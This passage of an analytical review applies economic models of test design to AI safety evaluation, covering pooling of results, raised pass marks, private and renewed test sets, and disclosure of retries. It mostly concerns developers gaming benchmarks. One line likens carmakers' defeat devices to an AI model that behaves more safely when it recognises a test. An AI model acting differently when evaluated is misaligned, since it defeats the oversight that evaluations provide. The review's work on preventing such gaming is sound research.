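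Pooling the bottom two results can work if safety effort also makes excellent results more likely, as in the earlier case where it changed the probabilities to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The developer then still gains 0.24 from effort, and nothing from gaming that hides failures. If the evaluator disclosed exact results, the developer would gain 0.40 from effort but also 0.20 from that gaming.

The example suggests that an evaluator should pool the range of results in which gaming works, provided that safety effort still earns enough to cover its cost. To apply this rule, the evaluator needs to anticipate gaming that nobody has tried yet, because pooling can create new reasons to game. In the example, pooling the top two results raises the reward for moving a model from the worst result to the next one from 1 to 1.22, which gives developers more reason to look for ways to hide failures.

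Saeedi and Shourideh derive a general condition for pooling only one end of the range. For each activity, they calculate how much a little more of it changes the probability of each result, as a proportion of that probability. Call this ℓ₁(*y*) for productive effort and ℓ₂(*y*) for gaming, where *y* is the result. They then compare how quickly the two change as results improve:

*r*(*y*) = ℓ₁′(*y*) / ℓ₂′(*y*)

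This ratio, *r*(*y*), measures how much a slightly better result reveals about effort relative to what it reveals about gaming. If better results always indicate more gaming, the monotone relative informativeness property holds when *r*(*y*) only rises or only falls from the worst result to the best. The rating that maximises welfare is then either upper or lower censorship. This is true even when better results always indicate more effort, although exact disclosure would then be best if nobody could game the test.

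Whether the best rating pools low or high results depends on how effort and gaming each affect the average result and the spread. In one of the paper's examples, effort raises results and makes them more variable, while gaming adds a fixed amount. If gaming is the easier way to raise the average, the best rating pools low results and reveals high ones, which are better evidence of effort. If gaming instead spreads results out more than effort does, relative to its effect on the average, the best rating pools high results. Both answers reverse if effort is the easier way to raise the average.

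No rating can separate the two activities if they affect results in the same way. In the example where the score is *a* + *g*, the evaluator sees only the total, and the developer reaches any given total with whichever mix is easiest. Saeedi and Shourideh call such cases reducible, and the best rating is the same as if there were only one kind of effort.

The condition can also fail when extreme results are common, as in the Cauchy and Fréchet distributions. The comparison between effort and gaming may then change direction more than once, and the best rating may pool several separate ranges. This could matter for AI if a few models fail far worse than the rest. The proof also relies on checking that developers don't gain from small changes in behaviour, which is enough only if they don't gain from large ones either. A developer might gain nothing from slightly more gaming but a lot from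 training on the entire test.

### Setting the pass mark above the true standard

A regulator that must approve or reject models can respond to gaming by making the test harder to pass. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies an agent that can secretly misrepresent its product to a test, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. It cites carmakers' defeat devices, which reduce a vehicle's emissions only during tests. An AI model that behaves more safely when it recognises a test would be similar.

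Suppose models' true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants to approve those at 50 or above. Approval gives a developer a payoff of 1, and each faked point reduces that payoff by 0.05, so no developer will fake more than 20 points. With a pass mark of 50, every model with a true score of at least 30 would pass. If the regulator raises the mark to 70, developers of models between 50 and 70 can still fake the difference, but models below 50 would need more than 20 faked points, so the regulator approves exactly the models it wants to.

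Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best tests rely on "productive falsification", in which safe developers cheat to pass. If safe developers could pass a test honestly, some unsafe developers would find it worthwhile to cheat on it.

If faking costs less, raising the mark is not enough. At 0.0125 per point, developers will fake up to 80 points, so every model with a true score of at least 20 would pass even with a mark of 100. The best test approves every model with a test score of 100, but it also gives lower scores a chance of approval, just large enough that developers gain nothing by faking the remaining points. A score of 40 would bring a 25 percent chance and a score of 30 a 12.5 percent chance. Safe developers fake enough points to reach 100 and pass, while unsafe ones show their true scores and pass occasionally. About 11 percent of unsafe models get through, compared with 60 percent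 if the regulator only sets the mark at 100.

An AI regulator would struggle to defend randomly approving models it knows are unsafe. If developers can fake results without effort or expense, the regulator learns nothing from a test unless it can detect the faking.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a test that reveals how much the agent has falsified. The audience can then discount a good grade when it sees signs of cheating. This works best with more than two grades, because their value can then fall gradually. Detection helps most when falsifying is easy. An earlier version of *Test Design Under Falsification* describes a test with one failing grade and a continuous range of passing ones. It makes the agent indifferent between all moderate amounts of falsification and gives the audience at least half of the value of full information. For an AI evaluator, this would be a reason to look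 for signs of gaming, such as test-like material in the training data, and report them with the grade.

These games treat each model's safety as fixed, so they do not directly show whether a higher pass mark motivates safety work. In the example with a mark of 70, however, each extra point of true safety between 50 and 70 saves the developer 0.05 that it would have spent on faking. A developer that can improve its model for less than that will do so instead of faking. Making faking more expensive therefore makes each point of real improvement worth more.

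A raised mark is unfair to honest developers. In the same example, a developer with a true score of 60 meets the regulator's standard but fails unless it fakes 10 points. A developer that refuses to cheat would have to improve its model further or lose approval to a less safe competitor.

### Giving less weight to measures that developers can game

Decisions about AI models are often a matter of degree, as when an insurer sets a premium. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much such a decision should depend on a score that agents can manipulate. In their model, the score is

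*x* = η + *m*βγ

In AI terms, η is the model's true safety, β is the score's weight in the decision, γ is the developer's ability to game the score, and *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate. Developers game the score more as β increases.

Gaming makes the score less informative here only because some developers are better at it than others. If they were all equally good at it, the audience could subtract the same amount from each score. Because they differ, a high score could come from a safe model or from a developer that is good at gaming the test.

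In their numerical example, *m* is 1, true safety and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. After correction for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error of the decision is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in safety, and the second is the error from gaming. An insurer that took scores at face value, with a weight of 1, would have an error of 1, the same as if it ignored the scores. If it kept adjusting the weight to fit the latest data, it would settle at 0.68, where the error is about 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of about 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy by itself, and it makes the scores more reliable because developers game them less.

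The insurer must commit to the lower weight. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are reliable enough to justify 0.74, so the insurer will be tempted to raise it. Competition makes the commitment harder to keep, because an insurer that deliberately underuses the scores will lose business to one that does not.

Frankel and Kartik find that the best weight falls towards zero as manipulation becomes easier or the stakes rise. They also show that commitment can bring much larger gains when the agents who game most have the worst products. They consider this plausible for online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also sell lower-quality products. The same might be true of AI companies, but the paper has no evidence on them.

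An AI evaluator usually cannot choose how much weight customers give its score, but it can choose how to combine several measures into that score. Ball studies this problem in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025). Frankel and Kartik describe the paper as a model of an intermediary that commits to a scoring rule and leaves the decisions to others. A safety index could, for example, give less weight to public questions than to tests by experts who write new attacks for each model. If the evaluator also published the result of each test, customers could undo its weighting.

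Both models concern accuracy and treat everything agents do to raise their scores as gaming. If developers can also do real safety work, giving a measure less weight reduces the reward for that work too, as halving *r* did in the *a* + *g* example. Reducing a measure's weight is therefore safest when the measure responds much more to gaming than to real improvement.

### Whether developers will game or improve

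Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, compare agents that can only manipulate a test with agents that can only improve. Their evaluator has two criteria that may conflict, such as a chatbot refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones. Its first priority is never to pass a model that fails either criterion, and its second is to pass as many good models as possible.

If developers can only manipulate, the evaluator should set pass marks stricter than its true criteria, for much the same reason as in Perez-Richet and Skreta. It should also give the two tests one after the other, in an announced order. Strict marks exclude some good models as well as bad ones. The fixed order lets more of the good models through, because developers can manipulate more easily when they prepare for one test at a time.

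If developers can only improve their models, the evaluator should use its true criteria as the pass marks and give both tests at the same time. If the tests were separate, a developer could make its chatbot more cautious to pass the first and then more permissive to pass the second, ending up with a model that fails the first criterion. With simultaneous tests, only a model that meets both criteria can pass. The evaluator also does not need to know how hard it is for developers to improve their models. If developers can also game the tests, the evaluator needs stricter pass marks. To set them, it must know how easily developers can cheat, and if it is unsure, it must set them higher still.

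Qiu and Shan use their results to interpret bank regulation. European banks report their leverage and liquidity ratios at separate times, and some temporarily change their balance sheets around reporting dates. Large American banks report both ratios daily, so they have little opportunity to do this. The comparison suggests that testing deployed AI models often and without notice could lead developers to improve their models instead of gaming the tests, though regulation of the two banking systems differs in many other ways.

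When developers can either manipulate the test or improve their models, their choice depends on what each option costs. In an example from Qiu and Shan, manipulation costs 0.2 per unit of change and improvement costs 0.5, so every agent manipulates and the evaluator responds with strict tests. All the agents would be better off if they improved instead, but none can credibly promise to do so.

Attempts to game a test may also fail. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who choose between doing nothing, improving and manipulating. Improvement can guarantee acceptance, while manipulation is easier but uncertain. In this model, agents start to prefer manipulation once their initial quality reaches a certain level. The paper notes a possible parallel with students, since those who cheat typically have higher grades. An AI evaluator might therefore look most closely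 for gaming among developers that could nearly pass without it.

### Testing the safety work itself

An evaluator can check what a developer did to make a model safe, instead of testing only how the model behaves. *Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025) compares tests of outputs, the qualities that buyers value, with tests of inputs, such as money, effort and procedures. Certifiers already use both. The ENERGY STAR label for appliances depends on measured energy use, while ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, covers processes such as staff training and internal audits. LEED, a certificate for buildings, awards points for both measured performance and design practices.

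In AI terms, a developer with productivity λ invests *e* in safety, which costs *c*(*e*) and gives its model a safety level of λ*e*. As in Xiao's model, the audience pays for the safety it infers from the evaluator's label. The evaluator ignores what safety costs. Suppose productivity is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2. Different tests then give these results:

| Test | Share of developers that pass | Investment by each developer that passes | Average safety, all developers |
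|---|---|---|---|
| Exact safety scores | No pass mark | 1 to 2 | 2.33 |
| Exact scores above a minimum of 2 | 100% | 1.41 to 2 | 2.55 |
| Safety of at least 3.56 (best pass mark) | 67% | 1.78 to 2.67 | 2.37 |
| Investment of at least 2 | 100% | 2 | 3.00 |
| Investment of at least 3 | 100% or none | 3 | 4.50 or 0 |
| Step test | 100% | 2.40 to 2.89 | 4.17 |

In this example, what the evaluator tests matters much more than how finely it reports the result. The three tests of safety differ by less than 10 percent, and all do worse than a modest investment requirement.

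Output tests do badly because they let more productive developers pass with less investment. With a pass mark of 3.56, the most productive developer needs to invest only 1.78, while the least productive one that passes invests 2.67. The most productive developer should invest more than the other, because each unit it invests produces the most safety.

An input test sets the same requirement for every developer. With a requirement of 3, each developer that passes spends 4.5. If they all pass, average safety is 4.5, so the audience pays enough to cover the cost. The least productive developer's model has a safety level of only 3, but it sells for the same price as the safer models because they all get the same label.

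That dependence on the average also makes the test fragile. If the audience suspects that only the least productive developers would pass, it will pay only 3 for a pass, and no developer will spend 4.5 to earn 3. Nobody passes, so the audience never sees evidence that could correct its suspicion. The evaluator can prevent this by lowering the requirement to 2, which costs 2 to meet and guarantees a safety level of at least 2, but average safety is then only 3.

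Camboni and Carnehl prove that an input test is best if the evaluator can count on favourable beliefs. If the evaluator must guard against unfavourable ones, the best pass/fail test is the one with two ways to pass, which they call a step test. In the example, a developer passes if its model reaches a safety level of 4.81, or if the model reaches 2.89 and the developer has invested at least 2.89.

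With the lower safety threshold, even the most suspicious audience will pay at least 2.89 for a pass. The most productive developer can reach 4.81 at a cost of 2.89, so it is willing to pass regardless of what the audience believes. Once the most productive developers pass, the audience pays more for a pass, which makes passing worthwhile for the others too. The investment requirement stops most of them from investing too little. With more than two grades, the cautious evaluator's best test still combines inputs and outputs.

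If Camboni and Carnehl's model were applied to AI, which they do not discuss, outputs would be measured behaviour, such as the share of hazardous requests that get unsafe answers. Inputs would be safety processes, such as adversarial testing before release, monitoring of models in use and investigation of incidents. A step test might certify any chatbot that gives unsafe answers to less than 1 percent of hazardous requests, and also one that does so for less than 5 percent if its developer had completed a specified programme of adversarial testing.

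However, their model leaves out gaming. In it, developers can hide evidence of investment but cannot fabricate it, and every unit they invest makes the product safer. An AI company could hold safety reviews that change nothing, or pay for adversarial testing and ignore the findings. If the evaluator counts reviews or hours of testing, developers can raise those counts with little effort, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies to them as well. An evaluator would have to check whether the work led to changes in the AI model.

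Gaming also weakens the step test's high threshold. A developer that is good at gaming can reach a very high score with little safety work, just as a highly productive one can, and it then does not have to show that it invested anything. The evaluator could prevent this by requiring every developer to meet both an investment threshold and a safety threshold. In the example, this would lower average safety with honest developers from 4.17 to about 3.5, because the common investment threshold must be low enough for the most able developer to accept even when the audience is suspicious. Average safety would still be well above what any test of safety alone achieves, so the stricter rule looks like the better choice where scores are easy to inflate.

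## Models of how much of the test to reveal

An evaluator can make gaming harder by withholding its test items. But developers use what they know about a test to decide which safety problems to work on, so secrecy can also affect real safety effort. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they could not know which part of it the examiners would pick.

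### When secrecy spreads effort and when it discourages it

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams with police checks on speeding. If the police can watch only a few stretches of road and keep the locations secret, drivers may decide the risk of a fine is too small to justify slowing down anywhere. If the police announce the locations, drivers at least slow down there. Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what an exam requires when students find learning difficult, but can be vaguer with more able students.

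In AI terms, suppose that ten hazards matter equally and the evaluator can test only two. A developer loses 1 for each tested hazard that its model handles badly. If the evaluator names the two hazards in advance, a safeguard against either one saves the developer 1, and any other safeguard saves it nothing. If the evaluator secretly draws two of the ten, each safeguard saves 0.2 on average. If it announces a shortlist of six and draws two of those, each safeguard on the list saves 0.33 on average. The table shows how many hazards the developer guards against.

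| Cost of each safeguard | Two hazards announced | Two drawn from a shortlist of six | Two drawn from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Full secrecy works best if safety work costs developers little. The ideal shortlist of what the test might cover is the longest one for which the developer will still guard against every item. AI companies probably differ a lot in these costs, so a secret test that leads a large company to guard against everything could lead a small one to give up. A high pass mark can also make a small company give up.

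In this example the developer decides on each safeguard separately. Secrecy may not spread effort if work on one hazard makes work on another harder, for instance because both need the same staff. Ederer and colleagues study an agent with two such tasks, one of which it finds easier. Only the agent knows which. When both tasks earn the same known reward, the agent works only on the easier one. Even if the agent can choose among reward schemes, no set of schemes gets both types of agent to work on both tasks as long as rewards are known and proportional to results.

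Ederer and colleagues then let a coin toss decide which task earns the higher reward, and the agent works before learning the outcome. A sufficiently risk-averse agent protects itself by working on both tasks. Suppose the harder task takes 25 percent more effort per unit, and only the task that wins the toss earns anything, at a reward rate of 1. By their formulas, an agent with a risk aversion of 4 does 0.23 units of the easier task and 0.17 of the harder one. With a risk aversion of 1, it does 0.32 and 0.10 units. At 0.5, it does only the easier task.

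The coin toss is costly because the principal must pay the agent for bearing the risk. Known weights are better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier and can reward the other one more, if the agent is not very averse to risk, or if balanced effort matters little. Secrecy works best when the agent finds the tasks almost equally easy and strongly dislikes risk, and when measurement errors are small or affect both tasks alike. An AI evaluator doesn't pay developers, so they would bear the risk without compensation. A start-up about to raise money might fear a bad result enough to prepare for everything, while a large company with many products could accept the risk and do only the easy work.

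### Why a fixed public test can fail

Ederer and colleagues assume that the principal can measure and reward every task that matters. An AI evaluator cannot, because it does not know all the ways a model might be dangerous. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, builds its model around this ignorance.

A task in their model can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark. *F* is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and μ gives each task a weight, such as how often it comes up in use. The value of an AI model is its average score over *F*, weighted by μ. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know others, for example because it found a hazard in its internal testing.

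As in the earlier games, the evaluator announces its rules before the developer builds its model, but here the developer's payoff is its score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, only those tasks affect the payoff, so the developer specialises in them. This can happen even if no test questions leak, and the model really does improve on the listed tasks.

Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed public test that leaves out part of *F* can fail. Their proof considers a model that the developer would not choose under the published test. That model could be the best at an omitted task that matters more than everything on the test. Society would then prefer that model, but the developer would have no reason to build it. The proof does not show that such cases are common, and a public test could still work well if the skills it rewards carry over to the tasks it omits.

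### How one private task can broaden effort

The evaluator could instead draw one task at random from those it has and reveal it only after the developer has finished the model. The developer does not know which tasks the evaluator has, so it forms a belief π̃ about how likely each task is to come up and builds the model with the highest expected score under that belief. If the developer thinks the evaluator might have a test for some hazard, it has a reason to work on that hazard, even if no such test exists. The evaluator can therefore get developers to work on hazards that they know about and it does not.

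For example, suppose society gives weights of 0.5 to jailbreaks, 0.3 to weapons advice and 0.2 to deception, but the evaluator can test only for jailbreaks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the developer has limited capacity, so the squares of its three scores can add up to at most 1.

| Test and developer's belief | Jailbreaks | Weapons advice | Deception | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of jailbreaks | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
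| Private test; expects jailbreaks (60%) or weapons advice (40%) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Private test; belief matches society's weights | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from a private test is at most

4*B* · TV(μ, π̃)

Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. The developer picks the model that scores best under π̃, so its choice can fall short under μ only to the extent that models' scores under π̃ and μ differ. This difference enters the bound twice, once for the developer's choice and once for the model that society would prefer.

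In the middle row of the table, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. With *B* = 1, the bound is 0.8, while the actual loss is about 0.03. A tighter calculation would halve the bound to 0.4, which is still far too loose to predict how much safety an evaluator gains by keeping its test private. The bound does show that the loss disappears if the developer's belief matches society's weights.

The method therefore depends on developers knowing about the important hazards and believing that the evaluator might test for them. If an evaluator admits it has no test for deception, developers can neglect deception without hurting their scores, although the public would want to know about the gap. The weighted average is also a questionable goal for safety. The middle developer in the table scores zero on deception and still does better overall than one that trains for the public test. If μ reflects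 how often a task comes up, a rare catastrophic hazard will get little weight, so a safety evaluator should weight tasks by expected harm instead.

### Leakage and renewal

A score from one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use several, and it will usually test new AI models repeatedly. In the repeated version of the theoretical model, the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards. That assumption is realistic when an evaluator tests an AI model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can record every prompt. Over time the developer learns what the evaluator tends to test, and specialises in it.

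Schools offer a parallel. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of their state's earlier tests, which suggests that teachers had focused on the predictable topics. Writing new questions on the same topics would not have prevented this.

After *t* rounds, the developer has seen *kt* tasks. It averages what it has seen with its initial belief, and gives the observed tasks a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|), where |*F*| is the number of tasks that matter. If its initial belief matched society's weights, the loss is at most

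4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + |*F*|)

With 400 tasks in *F* and ten per round, the weight on past tests is 20 percent after ten rounds and 50 percent after forty. With one task per round, it is 9 percent after forty. These figures assume that the developer trusts its initial belief as much as 400 observed tasks. If it trusted that belief only as much as 40 observed tasks, the weight would reach 50 percent after four rounds of ten.

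A developer's learning about the test does harm only because the evaluator's tasks are unrepresentative. If the test weighted tasks as society does, a developer that knew exactly what was tested would build the model that society wants. Truong and colleagues therefore let the evaluator change the distribution of tasks as well as the questions. Before each round, the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage, perhaps through incident reports or an audit, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. After ten rounds, about 35 percent of the original distribution remains at ρ = 0.1, and about 11 percent at ρ = 0.2. As the test becomes more representative, specialising in it does less damage. Some misalignment can remain, because each correction covers only tasks near one gap.

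### How many tasks to use in each round

More tasks make the score more precise but teach developers more about the test. If scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of σ, an average over *k* tasks has a variance of about σ²/*k*. Renewal makes old observations obsolete, so in the long run a developer has about *k*/ρ useful ones. Putting that number into the weight on past tests gives *k*/(ρ|*F*| + *k*). Truong and colleagues drop the factor 4*B* and add the two costs:

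*L*(*k*) = σ²/*k* + *k*/(ρ|*F*| + *k*)

The total is lowest where one more task reduces the noise by as much as it increases the leakage:

σ²/*k*² = ρ|*F*| / (ρ|*F*| + *k*)²

Taking square roots gives σ(ρ|*F*| + *k*) = *k*√(ρ|*F*|), so the best number of tasks is

*k** = σρ|*F*| / (√(ρ|*F*|) − σ)

With |*F*| = 400 and σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1, *k** is about 3.4 at ρ = 0.1 and 4.7 at ρ = 0.2. Faster renewal allows more tasks because developers' knowledge goes out of date sooner. If ρ|*F*| ≤ σ², there is no such balance, and the evaluator should use as many tasks as it can, because developers will learn the test anyway and using fewer tasks would only add noise.

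The table gives the costs at ρ = 0.1.

| Tasks per round | Cost of noise | Cost of leakage | Total | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 | 50 points |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 29 points |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 16 points |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.714 | 0.717 | 5 points |

A score that is typically wrong by 29 points out of 100 would be almost useless to a customer or an insurer. The formula permits this error because it adds a variance to a loss of safety with equal weight. Changing the weights by keeping the factor 4*B*, with *B* = 1, would lower *k** at ρ = 0.1 from 3.4 to 1.6.

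Noise also weakens the developer's incentive in a way that the model leaves out. In the model, the developer's payoff is the score itself, but a real developer depends on an audience that will discount unreliable scores. Suppose the true safety of different models typically varies by 10 points. A rational buyer who sees a score based on three tasks should adjust its estimate of a model's safety by only 11 percent of any difference in scores, compared with 80 percent for a hundred tasks. With three tasks, the developer would receive about a ninth of the reward for a real improvement. This is a strong reason to use many more tasks than the formula suggests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also simulates a market in which scores are noisier when a test relies on fewer private items.

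An evaluator can avoid much of the trade-off if developers never see the tasks. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe how the American standards agency NIST tests face recognition software. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on data it often keeps secret even after the evaluation. If an AI evaluator could run a model on its own computers, or on sealed ones, it could use hundreds of tasks, and developers would learn only what the published scores revealed.

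### A simulation with MMLU-Pro

To test their theory, Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning questions. From 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions, they estimated that eight underlying skills explained the results. They then built a pool of 400 tasks and gave the simulated evaluator only the 90 that depended on four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

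In a single round, the developer trained for the four known skills when the evaluator published its tasks, however many it published. A private test worked better the more skills the developer knew about. Under a private test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on came close to the social optimum. It needed both, so a private test would do less for a small company with few tests of its own.

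Without renewal, the developer's specialisation kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, specialisation rose at first and then declined. The worst results came from using many tasks and renewing them slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider the default for many public benchmarks.

The simulation gives much weaker support to the exact formulas. With 32 tasks per round and ρ = 0.1, the theoretical limit on misalignment settles near 0.4, but the simulated value stays below 0.01. The simulation and the formula also disagree on the best number of tasks. With σ set to √2, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1, the formula gives 9.7 tasks at ρ = 0.01 and 11.5 at ρ = 0.1, while the simulated cost was lowest at 3 and 34 tasks, respectively. Truong and colleagues point out that at ρ = 0.1 the cost is nearly the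 same across a wide range of task numbers. The qualitative advice to renew quickly, and to reveal less when renewal is slow, is therefore more reliable than any particular value of *k**.

No real developer took part, and MMLU-Pro does not measure safety. Nobody has estimated ρ for a real evaluator, but it may be low. Stanford's public benchmark suite HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds every year.

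### What outsiders and developers lose

When an evaluator keeps its questions secret, outsiders cannot repeat the test, look for errors in the questions or check whether a developer has already seen them. They must trust the evaluator, which may have a conflict of interest. The benchmark paper that describes NIST's tests gives the example of Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests and also sells training data to AI developers. Its clients' models could do well on its tests because the training data resembles them, even if nobody intended this.

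The paper proposes keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The College Board does this with the American SAT exam, keeping live questions secret but publishing what the exam covers and how well scores predict college grades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators can be open about procedures without exposing live items. This would answer many concerns about trust, but it conflicts with the theory in *Strategic Evaluation*. A private test broadens developers' effort only while they are unsure which hazards the evaluator does not cover, and a detailed public design reveals those hazards. An evaluator might publish how it writes and scores questions, and say that it may add hazards without notice.

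Secrecy also deprives well-meaning developers of guidance on what to fix, although an evaluator could give it to them privately after a failed test.

*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) proposes giving a benchmark a built-in maximum score so that evaluators can publish it without inviting developers to train on it. For example, each question could have two correct answers, with the answer key accepting only one, chosen at random. A model developed without the key would then average no more than about 50 percent, so a much higher score would suggest that its developer had seen the key. This would detect memorised answers but not specialisation in the type of task.

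Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, suggest that the evaluator train every model on the same task data before testing it. They show that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome, because a developer can always gain by training slightly more for the test than a close rival. After the shared training, further preparation gains a developer little. In their case study, after 3,000 training steps by the evaluator, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. This approach suits comparisons of ability much better than tests of safety, because the evaluator would be training unsafe models to behave well and then scoring a version that the public never uses.

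### Measured gaps between public and private scores

If developers train on public tests, their models should do worse on private versions of the same tests. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a private counterpart to a public set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did up to 13 percent worse on it, according to *NitiBench+* (2026). In a comparison of 20 models reported in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), some models scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on public tests than on new tests of matching difficulty.

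*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well AI models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public tasks, and the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 9.6 percentage points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. Even if the public tasks are easier, that would probably raise all scores by similar amounts, which would not explain why OpenAI's gap is more than twice that of the open-source models. However, *MCP-Atlas* compares only a few models and treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that anyone trained on the tasks.

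Other recent tests show almost no gap between public and private results. In *GIM* (2026), which combines several kinds of reasoning, the two sets of results for 47 model configurations correlate at about 0.97, and most differences are within the margin of error. *GreekMMLU* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.99, though the correlation would be just as high if every developer had inflated its public score by the same amount. *NitiBench+*, a test of Thai law, ranks 13 models almost identically on its public and private questions.

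These three tests were new, so developers had little time to train on the public parts. Their results are most useful as a baseline, and *NitiBench+* describes a plan to treat a large gap in a future model as a sign that the model was trained on the public questions. Gaps are harder to compare across tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) proposes a score for how much public tests overestimate a model's ability, but the scores are comparable only if either the tests or the models stay the same.

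All of these tests measure ability, so the gap could be quite different in size for safety tests. A small gap also does not show that developers have stopped gaming, because the public and private halves of a test usually contain the same kinds of task, and a developer that trains on similar tasks raises both scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that training tasks can closely resemble test tasks even when the evaluator withholds the test. To detect such specialisation, an evaluator would have to compare its usual results with results on hazards that developers did not expect it to test.

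## Models of resubmission and diagnostic feedback

Even a developer that learns nothing about a private test can get an unsafe model through it by trying often enough. Suppose half of all models are safe, a safe model passes each attempt with probability 0.8, an unsafe one passes with probability 0.1, and attempts are independent. If every developer has a single attempt, 89 percent of the models that pass are safe. If developers can try ten times and nobody records the failures, 65 percent of unsafe models eventually pass, and only 61 percent of passing models are safe.

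The table also shows how much a developer gains by making an unsafe model safe. Under the table's assumptions, the audience knows how many attempts developers can make, and a developer's payoff is the probability that the model is safe.

| Attempts allowed | Unsafe models that pass | Passing models that are safe | Reward for safety, failures hidden | Reward for safety, failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
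| 1 | 10% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 19% | 83% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27% | 79% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 0.21 | 0.65 |

A second attempt helps even if failures stay hidden, because a safe model rarely fails twice. But with ten attempts and hidden failures, most unsafe models get the same label as safe ones, and the reward for safety falls by more than half. Disclosing the failures prevents this, because a model that passes on its first attempt is 89 percent likely to be safe, compared with 28 percent for one that passes on its third.

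Retries matter less when the result depends little on luck. If a test always finds a certain weakness, a model with that weakness will fail however often the developer submits it.

### Recording every attempt

A public record can also change how much testing developers do. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) compares public and private testing by an agent that wants a decision maker's approval. In AI terms, a developer tests its own model until a deadline, and a regulator then approves or rejects it. Testing may prove the model safe or dangerous. Proof of safety tends to arrive sooner, so the longer the tests find nothing, the less likely the model is to be safe. The developer would accept a lower probability of safety than the regulator, but neither wants to release a model it knows is dangerous.

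Suppose both initially think the model is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the regulator requires 70 percent. By the deadline, testing would find proof of safety for 86 percent of safe models and proof of danger for 63 percent of unsafe ones. If it finds neither, the probability of safety drops to 60 percent.

When all tests are public, a developer with low standards stops about halfway, just as the probability reaches 70 percent. Finding nothing for any longer would cost it the approval. It therefore misses dangers that it would have wanted to know about. When tests are private, the same developer continues to the deadline, reports any proof of danger and otherwise says nothing, and the regulator approves. Herresthal's formulas give these results:

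| Testing | Probability of safety the developer requires | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Below 48% | 100% | 58% |
| Public | 48% to 60% | 86% | 0% |
| Private | Below 60% | 100% | 37% |

The developer and the regulator both do better with private testing if the developer's standard is far below the regulator's and the regulator is initially inclined to approve. If their standards are closer, the regulator does better with public testing. The benefit of private testing also depends on the regulator treating silence as good news, and it disappears if the developer does not care about safety, because such a developer would have no reason to test even in private.

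Herresthal applies the model to studies of drugs already on sale. A compulsory registry could discourage a company from running a safety study, because the regulator might withdraw the drug on weak evidence of harm.

Inspecting private records at random can work better than always or never inspecting them. If the developer requires a 30 percent probability of safety, the regulator should inspect about 24 percent of the time. The developer still tests until the deadline, and the regulator approves 28 percent of unsafe models and 97 percent of safe ones. The regulator should inspect less often when its conflict with the developer is larger.

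For AI, this suggests treating official attempts differently from a developer's internal tests. An evaluator can disclose every official attempt and still let developers look for problems privately beforehand. Requiring developers to publish every internal result might lead the most careless ones to stop looking for problems.

### Moving the bar

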